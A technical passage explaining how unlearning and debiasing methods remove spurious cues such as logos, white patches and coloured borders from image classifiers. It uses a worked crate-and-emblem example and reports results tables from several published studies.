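On the 3s and 8s, choosing harmful images by their effect on demographic parity raised accuracy to only 71.5%, while choosing them by their effect on the difference within pairs raised it to 87.9%. Demographic parity compares groups of different images, which can differ in more than the cue.

### How reliable influence estimates are

Influence functions rely on the loss being convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point) and on the weights barely changing when an image is removed. Simple linear classifiers come close to meeting both conditions. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017), which brought the method to machine learning, Koh and Liang found that the estimates closely matched the results of actual retraining for a linear classifier of handwritten digits.

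Deep networks don't have a convex loss. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, compared influence estimates with the results of retraining for networks of different sizes. They measured the correlation between the two for the 40 training images with the largest estimated influence on a chosen test image. On handwritten digits, the correlation was 0.95 for a network with 2,600 weights but 0.24 for ResNet-50. On CIFAR-10, the correlation for ResNet-18 was 0.64 for the test image with the highest loss and 0.25 for one with a median loss. On ImageNet, the correlation for 50 training images was below 0.15.

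Part of the disagreement may come from the retraining used as the standard. On ImageNet, two more passes through the training set changed the loss on one test image by 0.68, which could easily hide the effect of removing a single photograph. Basu and colleagues suggest measuring the influence of groups of images instead. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) re-examines the earlier experiments and the usual ways of validating the estimates. Even so, *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) also reports that the estimates match retraining poorly for networks with several layers and well for linear classifiers.

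Fast model debiasing avoids much of this problem. The version with pairs doesn't rank training images, so a bad ranking can't mislead it. If the earlier layers stay fixed, the last layer is also a linear classifier on their features, and its loss is convex. Chen and colleagues' results for coloured digits are consistent with this. In one comparison, accuracy rose from 51.3% to 71.2% when they updated one layer and 74.2% when they updated two, but only to 61.5% when they updated all three layers they tried. The updates took 4 seconds for one layer, 433 for two and 496 for three.

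A last-layer correction only changes how much each existing feature counts towards "crate". If the network never learned good features for crates because the emblem made them unnecessary, the correction can't add them.

### Making the pairs

This method requires changing the cue without changing anything else. That is trivial for coloured digits and fairly easy for a logo, at least when pasting it on, but much harder for gender in a photograph. Chen and colleagues paired photographs of two different people instead of altering the faces. The people in each pair had the same label, opposite gender and as many other attributes in common as possible. A difference in prediction within such a pair could come from the lighting or the pose instead of the gender.

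Attempts to remove a cue can also fail. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* reports that an independent detector still found an object in about 20% of 5,000 photographs that an inpainting network had edited to remove it. The researchers found no failures when they checked a tenth of the data themselves, so some of the detections may be mistakes.

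In *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (2021), Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar also tested a correction that doesn't require editing pixels. Their image classifier used the presence of people to recognise tennis rackets. They trained a linear classifier to detect a person from the network's internal features, then shifted each image's features across the linear classifier's decision boundary to add or remove the person. This requires only a yes-or-no label for whether each image contains a person. On test data where people no longer predicted rackets, average precision rose from 79.9% to 81.0%, compared with 80.5% after editing the pictures. These differences are within the variation between runs.

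### Why the cue must be added as well as removed

Suppose a developer makes pairs only by removing emblems from crates. The update trains the network to give a higher "crate" score to a crate without an emblem. The network can do this by responding more strongly to planks, but most classifiers also add a constant to each class's score, and raising the constant for "crate" also raises the score. This slightly increases the "crate" score of every picture without an emblem, including a clean barrel. Pairs in which the emblem is added to a barrel lower the constant again, because the barrel has to keep a low "crate" score with the emblem on it.

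One-sided editing also leaves traces that become a new cue, as happens in mask-and-retrain. Plumb and colleagues designed their method, SPIRE, to avoid both problems. It adds and removes the object and the cue so that neither the cue nor the traces of editing predict the label. Their example uses 200 images, half of which show the object. The cue appears in 90% of the images with the object and 10% of those without it. They compare SPIRE with an earlier method that removes either the object or the cue at random.

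| Images with | Original data | After SPIRE | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object and cue | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Object only | 10 | 90 | 55 |
| Cue only | 10 | 90 | 55 |
| Neither | 90 | 90 | 110 |
| Probability of the object, given the cue | 90% | 50% | 62% |
| Probability of the object, without the cue | 10% | 50% | 33% |

After random removal, the cue is still informative, and its absence is still evidence against the object. SPIRE makes the object equally likely with or without the cue. The object appears in half of the images edited by addition and half of those edited by removal.

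SPIRE can do this only if it can change an image's label, for example by removing the racket from a photograph. Turning a photograph of a crate into one of a barrel is much harder, so in such cases SPIRE removes the cue wherever it appears and adds it everywhere else. This reverses the link between the cue and the label in the copies, but the grey boxes that cover the removed cues appear with the label as often as the cue did. A developer who needs only a few hundred pairs could balance the boxes by adding some to other pictures.

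Plumb and colleagues tried SPIRE on the coloured patches in skin-lesion photographs, using automatically generated outlines. Average precision on balanced data rose from 71.0% to 76.4%, with almost no change on the original data. But a patch's effect on the detection of malignant lesions shrank by only about a fifth. The data contained too few malignant lesions with patches, so this test used edited images, and the researchers warn that the editing may have affected the result. Adding patches as well as removing them helped, but it didn't solve the problem that remained after Nauta and colleagues masked and retrained.

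### Sorting images by object and cue

Sorting existing images can provide some of the same information as altering them. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* applies its method, PURGE, to models that answer questions about pictures. The PURGE-M version prompts GPT-4 for nine things that often appear with an object, such as water with boats. A detector scores the pictures for each of these cues, and the method keeps the one that misleads the model most. Pictures of boats without water form the retain set, and pictures of water without boats form the forget set. These sets don't follow the usual definitions, because the aim is to stop the model from answering "yes" when asked whether the forget-set pictures show a boat, whether or not it was trained on them.

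The most successful version uses negative preference optimisation, which adds this term for each image in the forget set:

(2/β) · log(1 + (P/P₀)^β)

P is the probability the model now gives to the unwanted answer, P₀ is the probability it gave before unlearning, and β controls how sharply the penalty depends on their ratio. The penalty approaches zero as P does, whereas the loss minimized in gradient ascent has no lower limit.

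PURGE also corrects CLIP on Waterbirds. One method in the comparison, from *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* (Yang, Nushi and colleagues, 2023), uses a description of the cue in words to train CLIP to separate the cue from the class.

| Version of CLIP | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 90.8% | 44.9% |
| Ordinary training on Waterbirds | 93.5% | 54.4% |
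| Fine-tuned on data derived from Waterbirds for PURGE | 81.3% | 77.1% |
| Yang and colleagues | 84.7% | 77.5% |
| PURGE-M | 90.9% | 79.6% |

Most of the rise in worst-group accuracy from 44.9% to 79.6% seems to come from the choice of data, since fine-tuning on the derived data already reached 77.1%. Unlearning added 2.5 points, with no margin of error given. Its clearer benefit was keeping average accuracy nearly 10 points higher.

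The results for larger models also suggest that PURGE-M mainly made them more accurate when an object is absent, and did little to reduce the cue's own effect. After PURGE-M, LLaVA-1.6's accuracy rose from 32% to 59% on pictures that showed the cue without the object, and from 45% to 70% on pictures with neither. Its accuracy was therefore 13 points lower with the cue before the correction, and still 11 points lower afterwards. For Qwen3-VL, a newer model, the gap was 12 points both times. These figures come from the training split, and the two groups contain different pictures, so they are weaker evidence than paired pictures would be.

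## Why forgetting the tagged images can leave the shortcut in place

Fast model debiasing corrects a network with images in which the cue contradicts the shortcut, such as a barrel with an emblem pasted onto it. Most unlearning methods don't have such images and use the tagged images of the target class and the retain set instead, on the assumption that a network will stop using the emblem once it is no longer trained on crates with emblems. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri, 2022) tested that assumption on very rare cues, and the networks kept using them.

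### A cue learned from three images

The researchers used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which each contain 60,000 small training pictures (handwritten digits and clothing), and CIFAR-10, which has 50,000. They added a fixed pattern to some of the training images in a target class, from a single image up to several thousand. Some patterns were small marks, while others were random noise that covered the whole picture but was the same in every image.

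To measure the shortcut, they defined a *spurious score*, which is the share of test images x for which

f(x with the cue) − f(x) > 1/(number of classes),

where f is the predicted probability of the target class. With ten classes, the probability has to rise by more than 10 percentage points. A truck whose probability of "aeroplane" goes from 2% to 15% counts, even though the network probably still labels it a truck. SLANT's score of the same name is defined differently, so the two aren't comparable.

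Yang and colleagues trained five networks for each setting. With the strongest noise pattern, the score rose significantly when the number of tagged images went from zero to three, on all three datasets and for both target classes. Accuracy on clean test images hardly changed. On CIFAR-10 it stayed between 87.6% and 89.3% whatever the pattern and the number of tagged images, so an ordinary test would have missed the shortcut.

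Natural cues could have a similar effect. Each photograph in NICO++ has labels for an object and a setting. The researchers removed one setting, such as autumn, from the training data, then put back a few photographs of it with a single kind of object. In five of nine trials, adding ten such photographs made a pretrained ResNet-50 give that object's label to significantly more pictures of other objects in the same setting.

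A small logo is harder to learn from so few examples. On CIFAR-10, the strongest noise pattern changed an image by an average distance of 23.2 (the square root of the summed squared pixel changes), while the largest of the small marks changed it by 4.3. Patterns that changed the image more tended to have higher spurious scores (a correlation of 0.84 to 0.98, depending on the dataset). Only simple fully connected networks learned the small mark from fewer than 100 images. ResNets and VGG-16 hardly learned it. The experiment therefore doesn't show that three photographs of a crate with an emblem would create a shortcut in a modern network, though the 400 in the crate set might.

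A linear model helps explain why a few images can be enough. When the share γ of tagged images is small, the amount that the cue adds to the target class's score is proportional to

γ · ‖cue‖² / (σ² + λ).

Here ‖cue‖ is the size of the pattern, σ² is how much ordinary images vary in the same direction, and λ is the strength of weight decay, a penalty that shrinks all weights slightly at every step. If ordinary images barely vary in that direction, as with a mark in a corner that is otherwise always black, σ² is close to zero and a tiny γ can produce a large effect. Stronger weight decay increases the denominator, and so does adding random noise to the training images. Both lowered the spurious score in real networks with little loss of accuracy, but neither fully prevented the shortcut.

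### Deleting the images afterwards

Yang and colleagues then tried to remove the shortcut from networks trained with 3, 5, 10, 20 or 100 images carrying the strongest noise pattern. They applied two methods to each network. The first was to continue training without the tagged images for another 70 passes through the data, the same number as in the original training. The second was a one-step influence update that covered all the tagged images as a group.

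Neither changed the spurious scores much on any of the three datasets. Networks trained with no tagged images had much lower scores. They are a good stand-in for networks retrained after deleting the tagged images, because removing a handful of images from 50,000 changes little else. Retraining from scratch would therefore have removed the shortcut, which was still there after 70 further passes.

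The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, may explain part of this. It began at 0.01 and fell tenfold at passes 40, 50 and 60, ending at a thousandth of its initial value. The description of the experiment doesn't give the rate for the extra passes. If they continued at the final rate, they would have changed very little in the network, whether or not it was related to the cue. The experiment also didn't include any method that deliberately raises the loss on the tagged images, such as gradient ascent.

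### Why clean images don't reduce the cue's weight

Even with a higher learning rate, there is a reason to expect this result. Suppose that the earlier two-weight crate classifier also has a constant b, so that

score = w·planks + v·emblem + b,

and that it converts the score into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−score)). The label y is 1 for a crate and 0 for anything else. For the cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to v is (p − y)·emblem, so one training step with learning rate η and weight decay λ is

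v ← v − η·[(p − y)·emblem + λv].

In a clean image, emblem = 0 and the first term disappears, however wrong the prediction is. What remains is v ← (1 − ηλ)·v. With η = 0.01 and λ = 0.0005, each step shrinks v by five parts in a million, and it takes

ln 2 / (ηλ) = 0.693 / 0.000005 ≈ 139,000

steps to halve it. After deletion of the 400 tagged crates, 9,600 pictures remain. In batches of 128 that makes 75 steps per pass, so halving v would take about 1,850 passes. This ignores the four remaining emblems on other objects.

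Delete-and-retrain depends on the same zero gradient. Clean images don't change v, so a new network trained on them keeps v close to zero, where it started, while further training of the old network leaves v at whatever value the tagged crates gave it. Both procedures use the same data and the same loss, so the results differ only because of the starting point.

The figure of 139,000 steps depends heavily on the settings. Momentum, a common addition that carries part of each step into the next, makes steady shrinkage about ten times as fast at its usual value of 0.9. The last two rows of the table use Dolgova and colleagues' settings for training a ResNet-56 and a small vision transformer, ViT-Tiny, on CIFAR-100.

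| Settings | Learning rate | Weight decay | Steps to halve an unused weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 139,000 |
| The same with momentum | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 13,900 |
| ResNet-56, with momentum, at the initial rate | 0.1 | 0.0005 | 1,400 |
| ViT-Tiny, at the highest rate | 0.00005 | 0.05 | 277,000 |

At the ResNet-56 settings, 1,400 steps is only about seven passes through the data, so a developer could remove an unused weight by returning to a high learning rate for a while. But a rate that high also disturbs the weights the network still needs, and relearning them takes much of the work of retraining. Yang and colleagues list no weight decay among the settings of their main experiments. Without weight decay, an unused weight in this model doesn't shrink.

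Further training can still make the shortcut look weaker. Suppose v is 2 and a clean barrel scores −1.5, which is an 18% probability of "crate". Adding an emblem raises the score to 0.5, or 62%, and the classifier calls the barrel a crate. If more training on clean pictures lowers the barrel's clean score to −3, the two probabilities become 5% and 27%, and the classifier gets both pictures right. A cue-insertion test that counts only changed labels would show an improvement. But the emblem still adds 2 to the score, so it will change the label of any object that looks a little more like a crate than this barrel does.

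The influence update probably fell short for the same reason as one-step forgetting in the earlier two-weight example, because its curvature still includes the tagged crates. The logistic model gives an idea of how much remains. Suppose all n tagged crates are alike, the other weights stay fixed, and the penalty on v is ½Λv². At the end of training the pull of the tagged crates balances the penalty, so n(1 − p) = Λv. The curvature of the loss with respect to v is np(1 − p) + Λ, which equals Λ(1 + pv). Dividing the first by the second gives the change from one-step removal:

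Δv = −v / (1 + pv).

If the cue's weight v is 4 and p is close to 1, one step lowers v by 0.8, to 3.2. One step removes a smaller share of the weight when the weight is larger.

### Masked images and contrary images

Masking the emblem sets its input to zero, so a masked crate, like a clean one, has no effect on v. Mask-and-retrain works in this model because it starts from a new network. Fine-tuning the old network on perfectly masked images would keep the shortcut, just as further training on the retain set does. A developer who masks her data but continues from the existing weights to save time may lose most of the benefit.

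An image that shows the emblem on something other than a crate does lower v. For the barrel with an emblem, y = 0 and p = 0.62, so the gradient is 0.62 and each step reduces v. If the developer pastes emblems onto 1,000 similar pictures of other objects, the first pass at a learning rate of 0.01 lowers v by about 0.05, while weight decay lowers it by less than 0.001. The four emblems already on other objects lower v by only 0.0002 per pass, so deleting the tagged crates and relying on those four would take far too long.

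Training on contrary images alone would eventually push v below zero, because p never quite reaches zero and the gradient never changes sign. Tagged crates raise v whenever the classifier scores them too low, so training on both kinds of image leaves v near zero, where the emblem makes no difference. A developer who wants to correct an existing network should therefore keep the tagged crates and add emblems to other images, as in balance-and-retrain.

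### Where deep networks depart from this

The derivation is exact only if one weight responds to the cue and nothing else. The fully connected networks in Yang and colleagues' MNIST experiments come close to this in their first layer, where every pixel has its own weights. The corners of digit images are normally black, so clean digits produce no gradient for the weights attached to a corner pixel. The researchers plotted the largest weight leaving each pixel. The top-left corner was unimportant in a network trained without tagged images and became steadily more prominent in networks trained with 10, 100 and 2,000 of them.

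A convolutional network applies the same filters to every part of a picture. A filter that responds to the red edge of an emblem also responds to red edges on clothes and cars, so training on clean images changes its weights and therefore the effect of the emblem. But this training adjusts the weights to classify the clean images correctly, so the emblem's influence could shrink, grow or stay the same. In the deletion experiment, the noise pattern covered every pixel, and few pixels are black in every CIFAR-10 picture. Training on clean images must therefore have changed the weights involved, yet the score stayed about the same.

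*Understanding Fine-tuning in Approximate Unlearning* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about forgetting images in general. It uses a simplified model to explain why fine-tuning on the retain set preserves accuracy but forgets poorly, both when the forget and retain sets depend on separate features and when they share some. The tagged crates are a mixture of the two cases, because their planks also appear in the retain set but the emblem, which the developer wants to remove, hardly does.

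### Giving the tagged images random labels

Random-label unlearning does train on the tagged images. It gives each image in the forget set a random label and continues training, often with the retain set mixed in to keep the network accurate on other images. Because the logo appears in some of the training images, v receives a gradient.

Tagged and clean crates receive the same score when v has fallen from 2 to zero, but the gradient keeps pushing v down. Suppose half of the random labels are "crate" and half are "not a crate". The best prediction is then 50%, so training moves the score of a tagged crate towards zero. If training on the retain set keeps the score of clean crates at 3, v has to fall to −3. Adding an emblem to a clean crate would then lower its probability from 95% to 50%, because the classifier would treat the emblem as evidence against "crate". Drawing the labels from all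 ten classes would push v lower still, because only a tenth of the tagged crates would keep their label. A developer who monitors both scores could stop training when they match, but the method doesn't do this itself.

*Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) finds that, in linear and logistic regression, this method and gradient ascent do the most damage to retained images that resemble the forget set. For the tagged crates, those would be the clean crates. In the linear analysis, further training on the retain set can bring the predictions on those images back into agreement with a retrained model, but it doesn't guarantee agreement on new images. The remaining error on a new image depends on how much of the image lies in directions that the forget set spans. A barrel with an emblem can keep this error because it shares the emblem with the forget set and nothing in the retain set corrects it.

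### When the retained images still carry the cue

For the crates, random labels push the emblem's weight too far. The same method stops too early on the data set that Dolgova and colleagues constructed, where the cue accompanies every label in the retain set as well. Each example has a cue s = c·y, where y is the label (+1 or −1) and c is the cue's strength, plus two further coordinates, z₁ and z₂. The real signal is the product z₁z₂, and neither coordinate is informative alone. The forget set makes up a fraction ε of the data. With ε = 0.05, the two groups are:

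| Group | Share of the data | Cue | Product z₁z₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retain set | 95% | c·y | 0.05·y |
| Forget set | 5% | c·y | −0.95·y |

The product matches the label in the retain set and is opposite to it in the forget set, where it is 19 times as large. The two contributions cancel exactly when averaged over all the data, because 0.95 × 0.05 equals 0.05 × 0.95.

The network has a linear term for the cue and two squared terms that can represent the product. Along the training paths in the proofs, its score reduces to

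score = a·s + k·z₁z₂,

with a and k both starting at zero. When the network trains on everything, the signal for k cancels, so k remains zero and a grows without limit. Removing the forget set ends the cancellation. In a network retrained from scratch, a still grows, because the cue is still right every time, but k eventually grows exponentially faster. The first theorem states that the cue's strength relative to the product tends to zero, although in absolute terms the cue's coefficient never falls.

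This can take a very long time. The gradient shrinks as the network becomes confident, and a strong cue makes it confident before k has grown much. The formulas in the proofs give a rough estimate of the delay. With ε = 0.05, initial weights of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.01, the product becomes as strong as the cue after about 14,000 steps when the cue is weak (c = 0.1), but after about 10⁵⁸ steps when c = 1. In the second case, a developer would stop training long before then, and the retrained network would still rely on the cue.

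The second theorem concerns random labels. As with the crates, training settles where the score on the forget set is zero. There the cue contributes a·c and the product contributes (1 − ε)·k with the opposite sign, so the method has to raise k only until

a·c = (1 − ε)·k.

Dolgova and colleagues measure the strength of a feature by its variance across the data. That is a²c² for the cue and 2ε(1 − ε)k² for the product, and substituting the first equation gives a ratio of

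(1 − ε)² / (2ε(1 − ε)) = (1 − ε) / 2ε.

At ε = 0.05 this is 9.5. The imbalance is greater on retained examples, where the product is so small that it contributes ε·k to the score while the cue contributes (1 − ε)·k, or 19 times as much. Reversing the cue on any of these examples would therefore reverse the prediction, as it would have before unlearning. Adding the retain set doesn't change the limit, whatever its weight, because the cue is correct on every retained example and helps fit them all.

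Gradient ascent on the forget set, the subject of the third theorem, both lowers a and raises k, and nothing stops it when the score reaches zero. It reaches the balance of features found in a retrained network, but it starts slowly because the original network is very confident about the forget set. On an example with a score of 10 in favour of the right label, the gradient is only about 0.00005. Training took a long time to reach that score because its last steps were tiny, and ascent begins with steps of the same size. As the original training run gets longer, the time ascent needs approaches a fixed fraction of the retraining time. That fraction is close to 1 if the cue is strong or the initial weights are small.

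With the same numbers as before, the fraction is about 90% for c = 1 but only 2.5% for c = 0.1. Gradient ascent is therefore slow in the same case where retraining would take extremely long to stop the model relying on the cue. The theorem assumes plain gradient steps. An optimiser such as Adam, which enlarges the steps for weights whose gradients are consistently small, could escape the flat region much sooner. Once gradient ascent leaves that region, a keeps falling past zero, so the cue becomes evidence against the label it used to support.

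The construction only partly matches the logo case, where deleting the tagged crate images leaves almost no logos to support the shortcut. It is closer to a collection where almost every picture of a product shows the maker's logo and the developer deletes a few unusual pictures. Even retraining wouldn't be a good remedy there, because the logo would still predict the label perfectly.

### Eight methods on CIFAR-100

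Dolgova and colleagues tested whether unlearned networks also differ from retrained ones outside the constructed example by removing 20 of CIFAR-100's 100 classes, one from each of its 20 broader categories. They used a ViT-Tiny pretrained on a large version of ImageNet and trained 20 networks for each method from different random starting points.

They compared the networks' internal features as well as their predictions. They recorded the outputs of the last hidden layer on a fixed set of images and used principal component analysis to find the response patterns that varied most from image to image. Grouping similar patterns from the 20 retrained networks gave a list of features, each with a strength wₜ. For every feature, they then looked for the most similar pattern in any of the 20 networks produced by an unlearning method. If its correlation with the feature is ρₜ, the penalty is

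dₜ = √(1 − min(1, ρₜ/γ)²),

where γ is the correlation that counts as a full match. The overall discrepancy is

D = √(Σ wₜ²dₜ²) / √(Σ wₜ²).

If the retrained networks had three features of strengths 8, 4 and 1, and an unlearning method completely failed to reproduce the second, D would be 4/9, or 0.44. D is lenient in one respect, because a feature counts as recovered if just one of the 20 networks has it.

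Finally, the researchers tested how useful the features were for another task. They froze each network, replaced its last layer and trained the new layer on Flowers-102, a collection of photographs of 102 kinds of flower. They used flower images to measure the discrepancies in the table.

| Method | Accuracy on the removed classes | CIFAR-100 test accuracy | Discrepancy D | Accuracy on Flowers-102 |
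|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0.0% | 70.8% | 0 | 90.29% |
| Original network | – | – | 0.049 | 89.71% |
| Influence update | 100.0% | 86.7% | 0.050 | 89.69% |
| Representation unlearning | 2.8% | 70.6% | 0.079 | 85.61% |
| LTD | 0.0% | 65.9% | 0.099 | 85.49% |
| SalUn | 0.9% | 66.3% | 0.134 | 80.40% |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 0.3% | 65.0% | 0.139 | 79.62% |
| NegGrad+ | 0.0% | 67.4% | 0.144 | 84.44% |
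| AMUN | 2.1% | 65.4% | 0.151 | 78.00% |
| Random labels | 0.4% | 65.1% | 0.160 | 75.46% |

Test accuracy is low even after retraining because the test images include the 20 removed classes, which a retrained network always gets wrong. By the usual measures, every method except the influence update looks fairly successful, because the network stopped recognising the removed classes and its test accuracy was at most 6 points below that of a retrained network. On Flowers-102, however, random labels lowered test accuracy by almost 15 points, and plain fine-tuning lowered it by more than 10.

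Most of that loss comes from damage to features that retraining would have kept. The original network, which had forgotten nothing, did almost as well on flowers as the retrained one, and so did the influence update, which left accuracy on the removed classes at 100%. A poor result on Flowers-102 is therefore a sign of this damage, but accuracy there doesn't show whether a shortcut has survived. For someone correcting a logo shortcut, the figures are mainly a warning about what else might change, especially if she plans to use the network as a starting point for other classifiers.

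Dolgova and colleagues tested whether the missing features caused the loss. They took the responses that the retrained networks had and SalUn's networks lacked, added them to SalUn's features, and trained a new last layer. This recovered most of the lost accuracy on Flowers-102 and on a set of cat and dog photographs, while adding the same number of random responses did not. The result makes coincidence an unlikely explanation, though the method isn't a practical repair because it requires the retrained network.

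Fine-tuning on the retain set lowered accuracy on the removed classes to 0.3%. This is still consistent with the logistic model, because removing a class is different from removing a cue. Each picture of a retained class trains a classifier with 100 outputs to reject the other 99 labels, including the 20 removed ones. Every step therefore lowers the scores of the removed classes, and the network soon stops predicting them. Pictures without the emblem do not weaken the network's response to it in this way. Success at removing a class is thus weak evidence that a method can remove a cue, and most published tests of unlearning remove classes or individual images.

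Matching predictions may also be temporary. Suppose an unlearned and a retrained network give identical scores, and a developer trains the last layer of each on one more image, xᵢ. The score of another image, xⱼ, changes in proportion to φ(xᵢ)·φ(xⱼ), the similarity between the two images' internal features. If the networks represent the images differently, their scores diverge after a single training step. In a network that still represents all pictures with an emblem as similar, training on one new photograph of a crate with an emblem would raise the "crate" score of every other picture with an emblem.

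The researchers' closest experiment to a logo used coloured borders. They chose 20 CIFAR-100 classes, half of them sea creatures such as fish and half plants. From the first group they removed pictures whose five-pixel-wide border was mostly blue, and from the second those whose border was mostly green. This forget set contained about 2,300 pictures, or 4.64% of the training images, and the network was a ResNet-56. Unlearned networks again had different features from retrained ones, and correcting the mismatch in SalUn's networks again brought their later behaviour closer to that of retrained networks. But the retrained networks had learned from data in which other classes, such as vehicles and land animals, could still have blue or green borders. The experiment also doesn't include a cue-insertion test, such as giving a bicycle a blue border to see whether the network labels it a fish, so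 it measures closeness to retraining but not how far any of the networks relied on the colour.

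## When only some of the tagged images have been found

Suppose the developer in the crate example has found only 40 of the 400 tagged crates. Deleting them and retraining leaves the association almost intact, as it did when she had found 300. An emblem still predicts "crate" with 98.9% probability after she deletes 40 tagged crates, 95% after 320 and 50% after 396.

Goel and colleagues call this problem corrective unlearning. The developer has the trained network, the training data and a random sample of the harmful images, and the best method is the one that needs the smallest sample. She can realistically get a random sample for the crates, because 100 crates picked at random would include about 40 with the emblem. If she instead collects the emblems she happens to notice, she will mostly find large, clear ones, and a method may then work less well on small or half-hidden ones.

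### A white patch tied to a wrong label

Goel and colleagues turned a few pixels white in the bottom-right corner of 500 CIFAR-10 training images, 1% of the total, and labelled all 500 as aeroplanes, whatever they showed. They did the same with CIFAR-100. They trained a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 and a much larger WideResNet on CIFAR-100, then gave each correction method between 10% and 100% of the patched images. To measure success, they added the patch to test images and counted how many the network classified correctly, which is close to a cue-insertion test.

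Two of the methods did not appear in earlier sections. The "bad teacher" method trains the network to imitate an untrained network on the forget set and the original network on everything else. Selective synaptic dampening shrinks certain weights without further training.

| Method | Share of patched images it needs | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-100 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
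| No correction | – | 90.5% | 73.8% | – |
| Delete-and-retrain | Over 80% | +0.8 points | +0.2 points | 50 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | Over 80% | +1.0 | +0.4 | 11 |
| SCRUB | Over 80% | +0.7 | +0.1 | 17 |
| Bad teacher | Over 80%, with limited success | +0.3 | 0.0 | 33 |
| Dampening | 10%, the smallest share tested | −8.9 | −3.3 | 2 |

Retraining was no better than leaving the network alone when fewer than 80% of the patched images had been identified. At 80%, only 100 of the 49,600 remaining images are patched, but a network can learn a strong pattern from far fewer. The results were similar when the researchers patched 100 or 1,000 images. Fine-tuning, SCRUB and the bad teacher method also train on the retain set, so the patched images left in it keep reinforcing the shortcut.

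Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024), in *Potion*, repeated the experiment and averaged the results over both data sets, all ten shares and all three numbers of patched images. They expressed accuracy on patched images as a percentage of what retraining achieves with a complete list. The uncorrected networks scored 18%, retraining 41% and dampening 83%. The 41% fits the earlier finding, since retraining would average between 35% and 43% if it had no effect at seven or eight of the ten shares and worked perfectly at the others.

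### Why a logo is a different case

In the logistic model, a frog labelled "aeroplane" because of a white patch can affect the cue's weight much more than a crate that carries an emblem and is labelled "crate". A picture's effect on that weight is proportional to the error p − y. Suppose everything in the crate picture except the emblem gives "crate" a score of 3. The probability of "crate" is then already 95%, so the error is only 0.05. In the frog picture, everything except the patch counts against "aeroplane". If that gives "aeroplane" a score of −3, the error is 0.95 and the effect is about 20 times as strong.

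Missing ten tagged crates may therefore do less harm than missing ten mislabelled frogs, and retraining might start to work against a logo shortcut before the developer has found 80% of the tagged images. The difference is smaller if the network learns the logo before it learns to recognise planks, which may well happen when the cue is simple.

Wrong labels can also make a method look more useful than it would be for a logo. Goel and colleagues tested the methods on PCam as well, a collection of tissue scans with only two labels, and SCRUB did well even when given a small share of the patched images. When there are only two labels, moving the model away from the wrong one moves it toward the right one. The tagged crates are already labeled correctly, so the same step would move the model away from the right label.

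### Shrinking the weights that matter most to the forget set

Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, designed dampening for privacy. It has three steps.

1. For each weight θᵢ, estimate its importance to the whole training set, Iᵢ(all). This is the average over the images of (∂ log p / ∂θᵢ)², where p is the probability the network gives to the image's label. It is large if small changes in the weight strongly affect the predictions.
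2. Estimate the weight's importance to the forget set, Iᵢ(forget), in the same way.
3. If Iᵢ(forget) > α·Iᵢ(all), replace θᵢ with βθᵢ, where

β = min(λ·Iᵢ(all) / Iᵢ(forget), 1).

Otherwise, leave the weight as it is.

The threshold α determines how specialised a weight must be before the method changes it, and λ controls how much the weight shrinks. The first step needs the training data only once, so a developer can save one number per weight and then delete the images.

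The logistic crate classifier has three weights: 4.5 for planks, 2 for the emblem and a constant of −1.5. The squared gradient for each weight is (p − y)² times the square of its input, and the constant's input is always 1. For simplicity, suppose (p − y)² has the same value, e², for every picture. The forget set is the 40 crates the developer has found, α is 15 and λ is 1.

| Weight | Importance to the forget set | Importance to all 10,000 pictures | Ratio | Before | After |
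|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planks | e² | 0.1e² | 10 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Emblem | e² | 0.0404e² | 24.8 | 2 | 0.08 |
| Constant | e² | e² | 1 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

Only the emblem's weight exceeds the threshold. Pasting an emblem onto the earlier barrel now raises its probability of "crate" from 18% to 19%, rather than to 62%.

The ratios would be the same with all 400 tagged crates in the forget set, because importance is an average and every tagged crate has planks and an emblem. Dampening can therefore generalise from a few tagged images to the rest. The 360 undiscovered images count towards the emblem's importance to the whole data set, but they are too few to raise it much. If 40% of all the pictures had an emblem, the ratio would be only 2.5. The method also never trains on the retain set, so the network can't relearn the cue. And since β lies between 0 and 1, dampening can't push the emblem's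 weight past zero and make the emblem evidence against "crate", as gradient ascent or random labels can.

However, the threshold must be between 10 and 24.8. At α = 5, the planks weight would also shrink to 0.45, and the classifier would give a clean crate only a 26% probability of being a crate. Planks have a high ratio because every image in the forget set shows a crate. The white patches were on images of all classes, so by the same calculation the object features would have ratios near 1 and the patch a ratio of 100, which leaves much more room for error than the logo does.

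Real networks are also messier than the example. A network that fits its tagged crates closely has tiny gradients on them, which lowers every importance in the forget set. If a few badly fitted pictures of other objects with emblems also raise the emblem's importance to the data as a whole, dampening might miss the emblem.

Goel and colleagues checked whether the patch's effect was concentrated in a few weights. The largest importance ratios in the patched network were around 800. In a second network, trained on data in which they had swapped the labels of half the images in two classes, no ratio reached 200, and dampening didn't correct the network at all. A logo's effect should be concentrated like the patch's, but the effect of a cue such as lighting may be spread over many more weights.

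### Less damage, and a stopping rule that doesn't fit logos

Dampening lowered clean accuracy because it also shrank weights that the network needed. Schoepf and colleagues attribute this to weights whose estimated importance to the whole data set is close to zero, where a small error in the estimate produces a huge ratio. They instead measure importance by how sensitive the length of the network's output vector is to each weight, which gives fewer extreme values and doesn't require labels.

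Potion also automates the choice of threshold. It starts with a high threshold and lowers it until accuracy on the identified images, measured against their wrong labels, has fallen to 20% of its original value. The table shows Potion's average results in the white-patch experiment.

| Method | Recovery on patched images, 10–100% found | Change in clean accuracy | Recovery with one image found | Change in clean accuracy |
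|---|---|---|---|---|
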